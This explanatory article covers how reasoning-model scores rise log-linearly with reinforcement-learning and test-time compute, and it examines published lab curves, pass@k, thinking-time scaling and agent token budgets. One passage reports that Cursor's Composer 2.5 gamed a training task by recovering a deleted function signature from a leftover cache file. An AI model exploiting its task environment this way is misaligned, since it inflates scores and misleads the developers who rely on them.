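# Log-linear returns to reinforcement-learning compute in reasoning models

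## RL compute, thinking time and the logarithmic axis

Reasoning models show log-linear returns to reinforcement-learning (RL) compute, meaning that each time a laboratory multiplies the computation it uses for RL by ten, the model's test score rises by a roughly constant number of percentage points. A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Like other language models, it first learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. During RL, it then attempts problems, each attempt receives a score, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) drew attention to the log-linear pattern with two curves for the model o1, and laboratories now design their training to produce it. Microsoft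 AI (2026) designed the RL framework behind its MAI-Thinking-1 model for "sustained log-linear climbs" lasting thousands of training steps.

### One step of reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek describes how it trained its R1 models, gives enough numbers to follow a single training step. The simplest of those models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to RL.

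Suppose the model writes 16 attempts at a competition question whose answer is 12. Because it picks each token partly at random, the attempts differ, and some end in a wrong number. A checking program reads the final answer from a required place, such as inside a box, and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. A reward that a program can compute is called a verifiable reward. For programming problems, the checker runs the model's code against a set of tests. DeepSeek also rewarded its model for using the required response format.

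Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The group's average reward is then 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.43. The software subtracts the average from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. This gives each correct attempt an "advantage" of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. A clipping rule discourages large shifts in one update. This procedure is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO.

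The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer and not on the reasoning behind it, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) stress in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the same work. An attempt that reaches the correct answer of 12 through two errors that cancel out is reinforced as strongly as a sound derivation. If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the update, as Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*. The model therefore learns only from problems that it solves some of the time.

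A real training step handles many problems at once. DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 attempts each, or 512 attempts per step, and ran 10,400 steps, for a total of more than five million attempts. Over that run, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a similar design, with 48 problems, 16 attempts each, and a reward of +1 or −1. In a typical run, 64 of the 80 processors only generated attempts, while the other 16 updated the model. Most of the compute in RL goes to generating answers rather than learning from them.

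### Paying once and paying at every use

RL compute is the total computation used in the reinforcement-learning stage of training. Some researchers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP), others in hours of processor time (GPU-hours) or, more loosely, in training steps. The RL stage for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Khatri and colleagues estimate that this stage used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. The developer uses RL compute once, during training, however many questions the finished model later answers.

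Test-time compute is the computation used to answer one question. A user can increase it by letting the model think for longer, by sampling several attempts and taking the most common answer, or by running several agents in parallel. Taking the most common answer raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7% with no further training, but the extra compute is needed again for every new question.

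RL compute and thinking time are hard to separate in practice. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during RL, although nobody had instructed the model to think for longer. A one-time training run can therefore increase the compute used for every later answer, and some of the gain on an RL curve may come from the extra thinking. Longer attempts also make late training steps use more compute than early ones, so a curve plotted against steps can have a different shape from one plotted against GPU-hours.

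### What the score counts

Most of the curves plot pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Since the result of one attempt depends partly on luck, evaluators usually sample many attempts and average the results. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses to each AIME question and calculated the fraction that were correct.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success is

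1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this quantity over all the problems in the test. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) displays three programming problems on which one model's single-attempt success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On those three problems alone, pass@1 would be about 36%, pass@16 about 68% and pass@1000 above 99%, for the very same model. In practice p is unknown. The paper therefore draws n attempts (200 in its case), counts the c correct ones, and computes the probability that a random selection of k from the n contains at least one of them:

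1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

A high pass@k is less useful to a user than an equally high pass@1, because a person or program still has to pick out the attempt that worked. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) treats pass@k as a measure of the range of problems a model could potentially solve. Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, RL raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024. The models had become more reliable on problems they could already solve, but no longer solved some that they had previously solved only rarely. One exception was a planning puzzle called BoxNet, which the untrained model hardly ever solved. There, RL raised pass@1 from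 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. A rise in pass@1 therefore doesn't show whether the model can solve problems that it couldn't have solved before, even with many tries.

### The logarithmic axis

The log-linear law has two constants:

score = a + b × log10(compute)

The logarithm counts factors of ten, so it is 0 for one unit of compute, 1 for ten units and 3 for a thousand. The constant a is the score at one unit, and the slope b is the number of percentage points gained per order of magnitude (tenfold increase) in compute. Cheng and colleagues write the same law as R(C) = R0 + B·log(C/Cref), where Cref is the amount of compute chosen as the unit.

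Take a model that scores 30% after one unit of RL compute and gains 15 points per tenfold increase.

| Total compute (units) | Score | Extra compute for the last 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | – |
| 10 | 45% | 9 |
| 100 | 60% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |

Going from 30% to 60% takes 100 times as much compute. If one unit is the compute needed to reach 30%, the first 15 points take 9 extra units and the next 15 take 90. Doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points, and each additional point requires about 17% more total compute.

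Plotted on an ordinary axis, these numbers make a curve that rises steeply and then becomes almost flat. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, they make a straight line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that readers misjudge such charts. In the familiar chart of Moore's law, the vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line means that costs grow exponentially while the score rises by equal amounts. The essay calls exponentially rising cost the "characteristic signature of brute force", though it adds that refined methods sometimes have the same property. Its subject is test-time compute, but the same arithmetic applies to RL, except that a developer can spread the cost of a training run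 over all the model's later uses.

The terminology can also be confusing. A chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis and a linear vertical axis is strictly a "linear-log" chart, as Forethought notes, but RL researchers call the relationship "log-linear".

### Why accuracy cannot follow the line for ever

Straight lines on logarithmic axes were already familiar from pretraining, where researchers plot the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Wolfe writes the relationship between loss and compute as an inverse power law, loss = a × (1/compute)^p, and estimates compute as six times the number of model parameters times the number of training tokens. Early studies found that the trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Under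 this simple law, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. With p = 0.05, for example, the loss falls by about 11% each time but never reaches zero.

Accuracy, however, cannot exceed 100%, and in the table above the next tenfold increase would bring the score to 105%. Accuracy also has a lower limit, which is zero, or 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options where the model can guess. A straight line in accuracy can therefore only be the middle of a curve that bends at both ends, and Forethought finds that published curves look nearly straight between about 20% and 80%. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) observed the full S-shape when it plotted accuracy against pretraining compute. For RL, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) shows that the S-shaped sigmoid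 formula reduces to the log-linear law over a limited range, with a slope that is small near the starting score and the ceiling and largest in between. The value of b that a laboratory measures therefore depends partly on how hard the test is for its model at the time.

Some of the bending comes from the measuring scale. *Universal scaling law* (2026) converts accuracy into ln((accuracy − floor)/(1 − accuracy)), where the floor is the lowest score the test allows, before fitting a power law to benchmark results. The conversion stretches the top of the scale so that 100% lies infinitely far away. A rating system without a maximum has the same effect. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) measured RL agents by Elo, the rating used in chess, and found that it rose log-linearly with training compute, regularly enough to extrapolate over two orders of magnitude. When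 a curve flattens near 100%, the model may still be improving, but the test may have too few hard questions to show it.

A reliable scaling law for loss also does not provide one for accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) treats converting loss to accuracy as a separate forecasting problem and collects cases where the conversion fails. Models with identical pretraining loss can differ substantially on practical tasks, and in machine translation, loss can keep falling while translations get worse. RL researchers avoid this step by fitting their curves directly to accuracy or reward, but they cannot use the long record of pretraining laws as evidence that their own will hold.

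### Two senses of a capability jump

A capability jump is a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicted, and its size depends on the variable the trend is plotted against. When that variable is compute, a jump is a score far above the curve that fitted the smaller budgets. For example, the model in the table would show a jump if it reached 85% at 100 units, where the line predicts 60%.

The other way to size an advance is by the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses this method for discontinuities, which it defines as advances that push some measure of progress well above an extrapolation of the past. AI Impacts' historical survey, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), lists ten technological events that each equalled more than a century of earlier progress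 on at least one measure, along with 53 smaller or less certain ones.

Scores can rise suddenly over time without departing from their log-linear trend against compute. Suppose a laboratory gains 15 points for every tenfold increase in RL compute and has been making one such increase every two years, so its scores rise by 7.5 points a year. If it then multiplies compute by 100 in a single year, it gains 30 points, equal to four years of progress at the old pace, but the trend against compute is unchanged. Forethought interprets OpenAI's o3 model in much this way. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, the best published score went from 32% for o1 to 88% for o3 within about three months. But the most expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times the test-time compute of the cheapest version of o1, and Forethought estimates that the cost would take about five years to fall back to its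 former level. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for that benchmark and had not tested the two models at equal compute, so the published scores do not show how much of the gain came from a better model.

The shape of the curve also depends on how compute is measured. At step 8,200 of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the length of the responses jumped. The jump would look gentler on a chart plotted against GPU-hours instead of training steps, because longer attempts take more GPU time to generate. On either chart, it resulted from the engineers' change to the length limit.

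Does a regular curve of score against RL compute rule out a capability jump, relative to either compute or calendar time? Or does it only show how expensive each further tenfold increase in compute is?

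## The curves that laboratories have published

Both readings rely on a small set of charts, most of them drawn by the companies that trained the models. The charts use different tests and measure compute in different ways, and some of the best known have no numbers on the compute axis.

### AIME scores for o1 and o3

OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 contains two scatter plots of pass@1 on the AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale, one for RL compute and one for test-time compute. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, so the plots don't show absolute amounts of compute, but the philosopher Toby Ord worked out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each axis spans almost exactly two orders of magnitude. By his reading, o1's score rose from about 33% to 66% as RL compute grew a hundredfold, or 16 to 17 percentage points for every tenfold increase. That is about half the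 slope in the test-time plot.

The curve in the RL panel ends below the 74.4% that OpenAI reported for o1 at its maximum thinking setting. The panel may show the model with a smaller thinking budget or before the end of training. The height of an RL curve depends on how long the model is allowed to think at each point, and OpenAI did not give that budget.

OpenAI showed the same result in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Although the paper is about programming, its chart of RL and test-time compute covers competition mathematics. For programming, OpenAI compared o1 with o1-ioi, a model it made by continuing o1's RL with a focus on coding problems. The rating on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, rose from 1,673 for o1 to 1,807 for o1-ioi. Calculating a slope from these two ratings would require knowing how much compute the extra training used.

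OpenAI extended the curve when it released o3 in April 2025. A new chart, shown about 19 minutes into a launch video, plots AIME scores over four orders of magnitude of compute, with o1 covering the first three and o3 the last. According to the research group Epoch AI, the presenters explained nothing beyond what was on the screen. Ord reads a rise from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is close to the slope of the first chart. This match only partly confirms the trend, because most of the second chart shows o1 again. The AIME also left little room to test the trend further, since another 15.5 points would have taken o3 past 100%.

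Epoch AI had to infer what the compute axis in the video measured, and concluded that it was most likely RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25%, which would be implausible if the compute included pretraining. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a fully pretrained model without this kind of RL, scored 9.3% on the 2024 AIME.

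In its written announcement, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) said that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude in both training compute and inference-time reasoning". This supports the tenfold increase in training compute from o1 to o3, but inference-time reasoning increased too. If the o3 points on the chart came from longer reasoning than the o1 points, some of the rise is due to test-time compute.

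### Steps and tokens in place of compute

Other companies later published their own charts. For Grok 4, released in July 2025, xAI moved from the AIME to Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert-level questions. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) plots pass@1 on the text-only questions against an axis labelled only "Compute". The company reported "smooth performance gains" while using more than ten times as much RL compute as before, on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The chart includes results without tools, with tools and with extra test-time compute, so RL does not account for the whole gain from the lowest point to the highest. xAI had also made its training six times more compute-efficient, so each GPU-hour produced more learning for Grok 4 than for its predecessor.

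Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) comes closest to stating the log-linear law directly. It has two plots of performance against RL compute, measured in training steps. The first shows log-linear growth in pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks. The second shows accuracy on held-out tasks, for which Meta claims smooth and predictable improvement without calling it log-linear. The held-out plot is better evidence of capability, because a model can improve on its training tasks partly by learning their peculiarities.

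Steps are an especially loose measure of compute here. Meta penalises long thinking during RL, and on some tests the model's reasoning lengthens, shrinks and then lengthens again. The compute per step may therefore fall as well as rise during the run.

Meta takes the rise in pass@16 as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without narrowing the range of its reasoning. Sixteen attempts are too few to settle that. Suppose the model solves a problem on 1% of attempts before RL and on 10% afterwards. Its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from 15% to 81%, even though it could already solve the problem before RL. Cheng and colleagues observed narrowing at 1,024 attempts, far more than Meta plotted. They also cite Meta's launch post as one of three sources that use the log-linear formula.

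Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) plots curves of pass@1 on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam, on a hard subset of the programming test LiveCodeBench, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Training began with a model that had never seen worked examples of reasoning, so the curves include the early stage in which the model learns to reason. They come from specialist models, one trained for science and mathematics and another for agentic coding, whose abilities Microsoft AI later combined in a single model.

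For the AIME and LiveCodeBench, each plotted value is an average over three adjacent checkpoints (saved copies of the model). If three successive checkpoints score 60%, 66% and 63%, the chart shows 63%. Averaging is a reasonable way to reduce noise from a small test, but it also makes any curve look smoother than the training run was, and would spread a sudden gain between two checkpoints over several points.

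*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a study of competitive programming, puts neither steps nor operations on the horizontal axis. It plots the accuracy of successive checkpoints against the logarithm of the average number of tokens the model used to reason, and finds a straight line. This becomes a line against RL compute only under a further condition. If

accuracy = a + b × log10(T)

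where T is the average number of tokens, and T grows in proportion to C^g as RL compute C increases, then the slope against RL compute is b × g. If responses stop getting longer, g falls to zero, and this formula predicts no further gain from RL. The paper calls the line an empirical regularity of its own training setup and not a universal law. Its main use there is practical. Engineers can fit the line to early checkpoints and compare two recipes without training either to the end.

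### Coding agents and wider tasks

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its Composer models to carry out whole programming tasks. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) shows two scores rising during RL, the average result and the best result among K attempts. The evaluation combines held-out tasks with CursorBench, a test Cursor built from its engineers' coding sessions. Cursor describes the improvement as steady but does not claim that it is log-linear. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor researcher Sasha Rush suggests that the model is learning new solution paths. When K is small, this inference is open to the same doubt as Meta's.

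The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, and was further pretrained on code before RL, so its gains over Kimi K2.5 come from both the extra pretraining and the RL.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 25.3 |
| Terminal-Bench, Cursor's measurement | 47.3 | 61.7 | 14.4 |
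| SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's measurement | 65.1 | 73.7 | 8.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 0.7 |

The gain from the same training therefore ranges from less than one point to 25 points. Cursor argues that CursorBench is closer to real work than the public tests, with vaguer instructions and larger code changes, and that its questions cannot have leaked into training data. But the test is private, so outsiders cannot rerun it, and it resembles the sessions for which Cursor trained the model. Two earlier models, Composer 1 and Composer 1.5, scored 38.0 and 44.2 on CursorBench. Cursor lists these scores without the RL compute used to reach them, so the three generations do not form a scaling curve.

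Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, shows why scores on training tasks are hard to interpret. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model improved during RL until it solved most of its training problems. Cursor then selected and created harder ones as the run went on, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. When the problems get harder, the training score can stay flat even though the model is improving. The score can also rise partly because the model is cheating. In one task, Cursor had removed a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. The model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered a deleted function signature from it. Scores from the beginning and end of a run are comparable only if they come from a fixed test that the model cannot exploit in this way.

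Cognition, another maker of coding agents, published a comparison that is closer to a controlled one. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that starts from the same pretrained model as its predecessor, SWE-1.5. Improvements to the recipe and infrastructure had made two orders of magnitude more compute available, and a preview from the unfinished run scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of longer software tasks. If that means 11 percentage points, and if the run had already used the full hundredfold increase, the gain is about 5.5 points per order of magnitude, a third of the slope on OpenAI's AIME charts. Because the recipe also changed, this figure does not isolate the effect of compute.

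The broadest claim about RL scaling came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel told him that RL had no publicly known scaling law. Amodei replied that other companies had reported scores on mathematics contests rising log-linearly with training time, and that Anthropic saw the same across "a wide variety of RL tasks". He did not provide a chart, name the tasks or give a slope. Because Amodei can see Anthropic's internal results, his statement is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond mathematics, but outsiders cannot check those results, and the company's business depends on continued scaling. In the same interview, he said that his remaining uncertainty about AI progress concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or planning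 a mission to Mars, and the published curves provide little evidence about such tasks.

### Selection and missing axes

Side by side, the main charts have less in common than the phrase "log-linear" suggests.

| Model | Score | Horizontal axis | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | AIME, pass@1 | RL compute, no figures | About 33% to 66% over 100 times |
| o1 and o3 | AIME, pass@1 | Compute, probably RL only | About 26% to 88% over 10,000 times |
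| Grok 4 | Humanity's Last Exam, pass@1 | "Compute" | Smooth gains |
| Muse Spark | Training and held-out tasks | Steps | Log-linear on training tasks, smooth on held-out tasks |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | AIME, LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified | Training progress over thousands of steps | Log-linear gains |
| Composer 2 | Held-out tasks and CursorBench | RL training period | Steady gains |

Most of the published curves are for mathematics and code, because a program can easily check the answers both during training and afterwards. As far as Ord knew in October 2025, the AIME was the only benchmark for which OpenAI had published RL training curves. A company also chooses which run to show and when to stop it. If it tries ten recipes and publishes the one whose scores rose most steadily, the chart makes a typical run look more regular than it is.

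Developers themselves say that many runs go wrong. Meta calls large-scale RL "notoriously prone to instability" in the same paragraph that presents its smooth curves. Cursor describes two failures in which training diverged, meaning that the updates made the model worse instead of better. One happened when a low-precision number format used a single scaling factor for a whole block of data. The other happened roughly a hundred steps into training, when engineers used a faster, approximate form of division. Neither failure appears among Cursor's published RL curves. The charts therefore show what more compute achieves once a recipe works, but not how often a new recipe fails at a larger scale.

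When the compute axis lacks figures, the cost is harder to estimate than the slope. If the ratio between two points is visible, as on the o1 chart, readers can calculate the gain per tenfold increase in compute. The result is still rough, because an error of three points in reading each end of o1's RL curve would put the slope anywhere between 13.5 and 19.5 points. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives similar reasons for caution about Ord's readings and adds that scaling trends are often sensitive to details that outsiders cannot see.

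Without absolute compute figures, nobody can plot two companies' curves on the same axis or work out what the next tenfold increase would cost. Outside estimates are a poor substitute. Epoch AI estimated that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10^23 operations and cost around $1 million, a fifth of the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek put the cost of R1-Zero's RL stage at $202,000. The two figures do not cover exactly the same training, but a fivefold error would shift a point by 0.7 orders of magnitude on the compute axis, equivalent to about 11 percentage points on o1's slope.

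Readers cannot infer the missing compute from test scores either. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored comparably to DeepSeek-R1 with an RL stage of about 10^23 operations, which Epoch AI estimates is a sixth as many as DeepSeek-R1's RL stage used. But Nvidia had first trained its model to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, so the model's score also depended on compute that DeepSeek had used.

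Academic and open researchers publish the figures that the launch posts omit, though their experiments are smaller. Khatri and colleagues cite the o1, Grok 4 and Muse Spark announcements as motivation for their work, and report using up to about 100,000 GPU-hours of compute. Based on its number of GPUs, xAI's cluster can run that many GPU-hours in half an hour. Cheng and colleagues, who also worked with small models, found that fitted curves reliably predicted mathematics scores up to about twice the compute used for the fit. The curves' predictions for coding and planning were more erratic because training on those tasks was noisier.

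## How accuracy rises with thinking time

Thinking time affects the height of every RL curve, so interpreting one requires knowing how thinking time alone affects accuracy. In the test-time panel of OpenAI's o1 chart, accuracy rises by a little over 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a model that scores 20% would exceed 80% with 100 times as much thinking. The RL slope is half as steep, so *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by Ord, estimates that the same gain would typically take 10,000 times as much RL compute. Many later measurements show accuracy rising more slowly with thinking time, and on some tests extra thinking adds almost nothing.

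The difference depends partly on whether the extra tokens go into one longer chain of thought, many separate attempts, or several agents working at once.

### One longer chain of thought

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so it does more work on a question by writing more tokens. Those tokens stay in its context window, the text it can read while writing, so later steps can use, check and correct earlier results.

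In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how thinking time affects accuracy in an open model with 32 billion parameters. They trained the model to imitate 1,000 examples of reasoning written by a Google model. This training used no RL and took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. To shorten the model's thinking, their software inserted the marker that ends it, which forced the model to answer from its reasoning so far. To lengthen the thinking, the software blocked that marker and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

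Accuracy rose with thinking time on all three tests, reaching 57% on the AIME at an average of about 7,300 tokens. But making the model think longer than it would have on its own added little.

| Test | Questions | Model stops by itself | Thinking extended | Extra questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 50.0% | 56.7% | 2 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 2 |
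| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 198 | 56.6% | 59.6% | 6 |

A gain of two questions could easily be luck. On the AIME, accuracy had levelled off by the time the software had blocked the end marker six times, and blocking it too often could send the model into repetitive loops. The context window sets another limit. When Muennighoff and colleagues instead asked the model for up to 512 steps of reasoning, its responses to 12 of the 30 AIME questions exceeded the window and accuracy dropped sharply.

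### Many attempts and a way to choose

Repeated attempts avoid the window limit, because each attempt starts afresh. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and subtracting this from 1 gives the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a hard problem with p = 1%, the results are:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Gain over the row above, in points |
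|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | – |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 53.8 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 36.6 |

On a logarithmic axis, the curve for this one problem is S-shaped. A benchmark mixes problems with different values of p, so its average climbs more gradually. Forethought points to *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study that ran models up to thousands of times on the same problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. In the middle of the range, most of its curves looked as straight as o1's. Because plain repetition can produce a straight line on such a chart, the line is no evidence that a model reasons in a refined way.

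The user still has to identify a correct answer. Of 1,000 attempts at the problem above, about 10 will be correct, so a user who picks one at random will still be right only 1% of the time. The user needs a checker, such as a test suite for code or a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The checker also has to be very accurate. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If 100 out of 10,000 attempts are correct, it will accept those 100 and about 99 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time. More attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

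Without a checker, the usual substitute is a vote, which takes the most common answer from many attempts. If the model gives the correct answer on 30% of attempts and its most common wrong answer on 20%, a large enough vote will almost always pick the correct one, even though most attempts fail. If the two shares are reversed, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer. Voting therefore helps when the correct answer is the model's most common one, as it was for DeepSeek-R1-Zero on many AIME questions. It does little for a problem with p = 1%. Muennighoff and colleagues tried voting with up to 64 attempts per question on their starting model, before its training on reasoning, and its accuracy stayed below the trained version's.

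The same researchers also tried selecting answers with a tree search, in which a second model scored partial solutions so that the search could drop weak ones early. With 16 parallel attempts per question, accuracy rose faster than with voting, although their token counts left out the second model's compute.

### Several agents on one task

In a swarm, several agents work on one task at the same time and can build on each other's results, which separate attempts cannot do. The main advantage is speed. In *Import AI 475*, Clark (2026) summarises an analysis by Ord in which four agents together needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent to do equally well. Each of the four used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time.

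In Ord's analysis, using ten times as many agents achieves as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. In general, n agents perform as well as one agent given n^λ times the tokens, with λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. If a single agent gains b points for every tenfold increase in tokens, using n agents that each use as many tokens as that agent adds λ × b × log10(n) points. When b is 20, giving one agent ten times the tokens adds 20 points, while using ten times as many agents adds 10 to 14. The gap widens with more agents, since 100 agents perform only as well as one agent given 10 to 25 times the tokens.

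One reason for the loss is that some steps have to wait for others. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) models a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps before it are finished, and simulates swarms of different designs. If a task has 12 equally long steps and six of them must be done one after another, a single agent needs 12 units of time and a swarm of any size needs at least six. Because the tasks are simulated, the results show how dependencies can limit a swarm but not how much real agents lose to them.

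Real agents also have trouble sharing what they know. According to Anthropic, coordination is much harder in large software projects, where the parts depend on each other, than in a search for software bugs, where one agent's mistake doesn't harm another's work. *Why one AI is better than four #598* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to agree on a decision. All four had evidence pointing to the wrong option, but only one or a few had the facts that led to the right one. Groups from most model families chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was the exception, at about 85%. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. On a task like this, splitting the evidence among more agents lowers accuracy and uses more tokens.

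### Token budgets on agent tasks

The widest set of measurements comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and adds earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests. Each model made ten runs at each task, with a limit of 5 million to 30 million tokens per run. When the text of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with a summary, so a run could be longer than the context window. The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half of the runs it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that the answer had been saved.

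The study compares scores at the token budget typical of published evaluations with scores at its own, larger limit. Because the gap between the two budgets varies, the last column converts each gain to points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Limit in the study | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
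| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

All five slopes are far below o1's on the AIME. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that larger budgets improve performance little on the two software benchmarks. The gain on TerminalBench is small partly because the budget grew by only about a seventh of an order of magnitude, and its slope is close to FrontierMath's. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower budget and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and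 the gain varied widely between models.

A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model hadn't identified which one. These curves therefore reflect the combined effect of longer thinking, repeated attempts and a perfect checker. A user who takes the model's first or last answer would see lower scores on most of the benchmarks.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, again counting any success.

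| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Attempts on the two question-and-answer tests are short, so starting afresh helps even at a fairly small budget. On the other three tests, the model has to write and run code over many turns, and below the crossover a tenth of the budget is often too little to finish the task. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget into ten runs. On FrontierMath, three of them (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) did better with one long run than with ten short ones.

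Much of the need for tokens comes from long tasks. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

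The curve can also be drawn using the length of tasks a model can handle. AISI estimates how long cybersecurity tasks can be, in human working time, for a model to succeed on 80% of them. For the best models, raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased that length about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. Like an Elo rating, this measure has no maximum.

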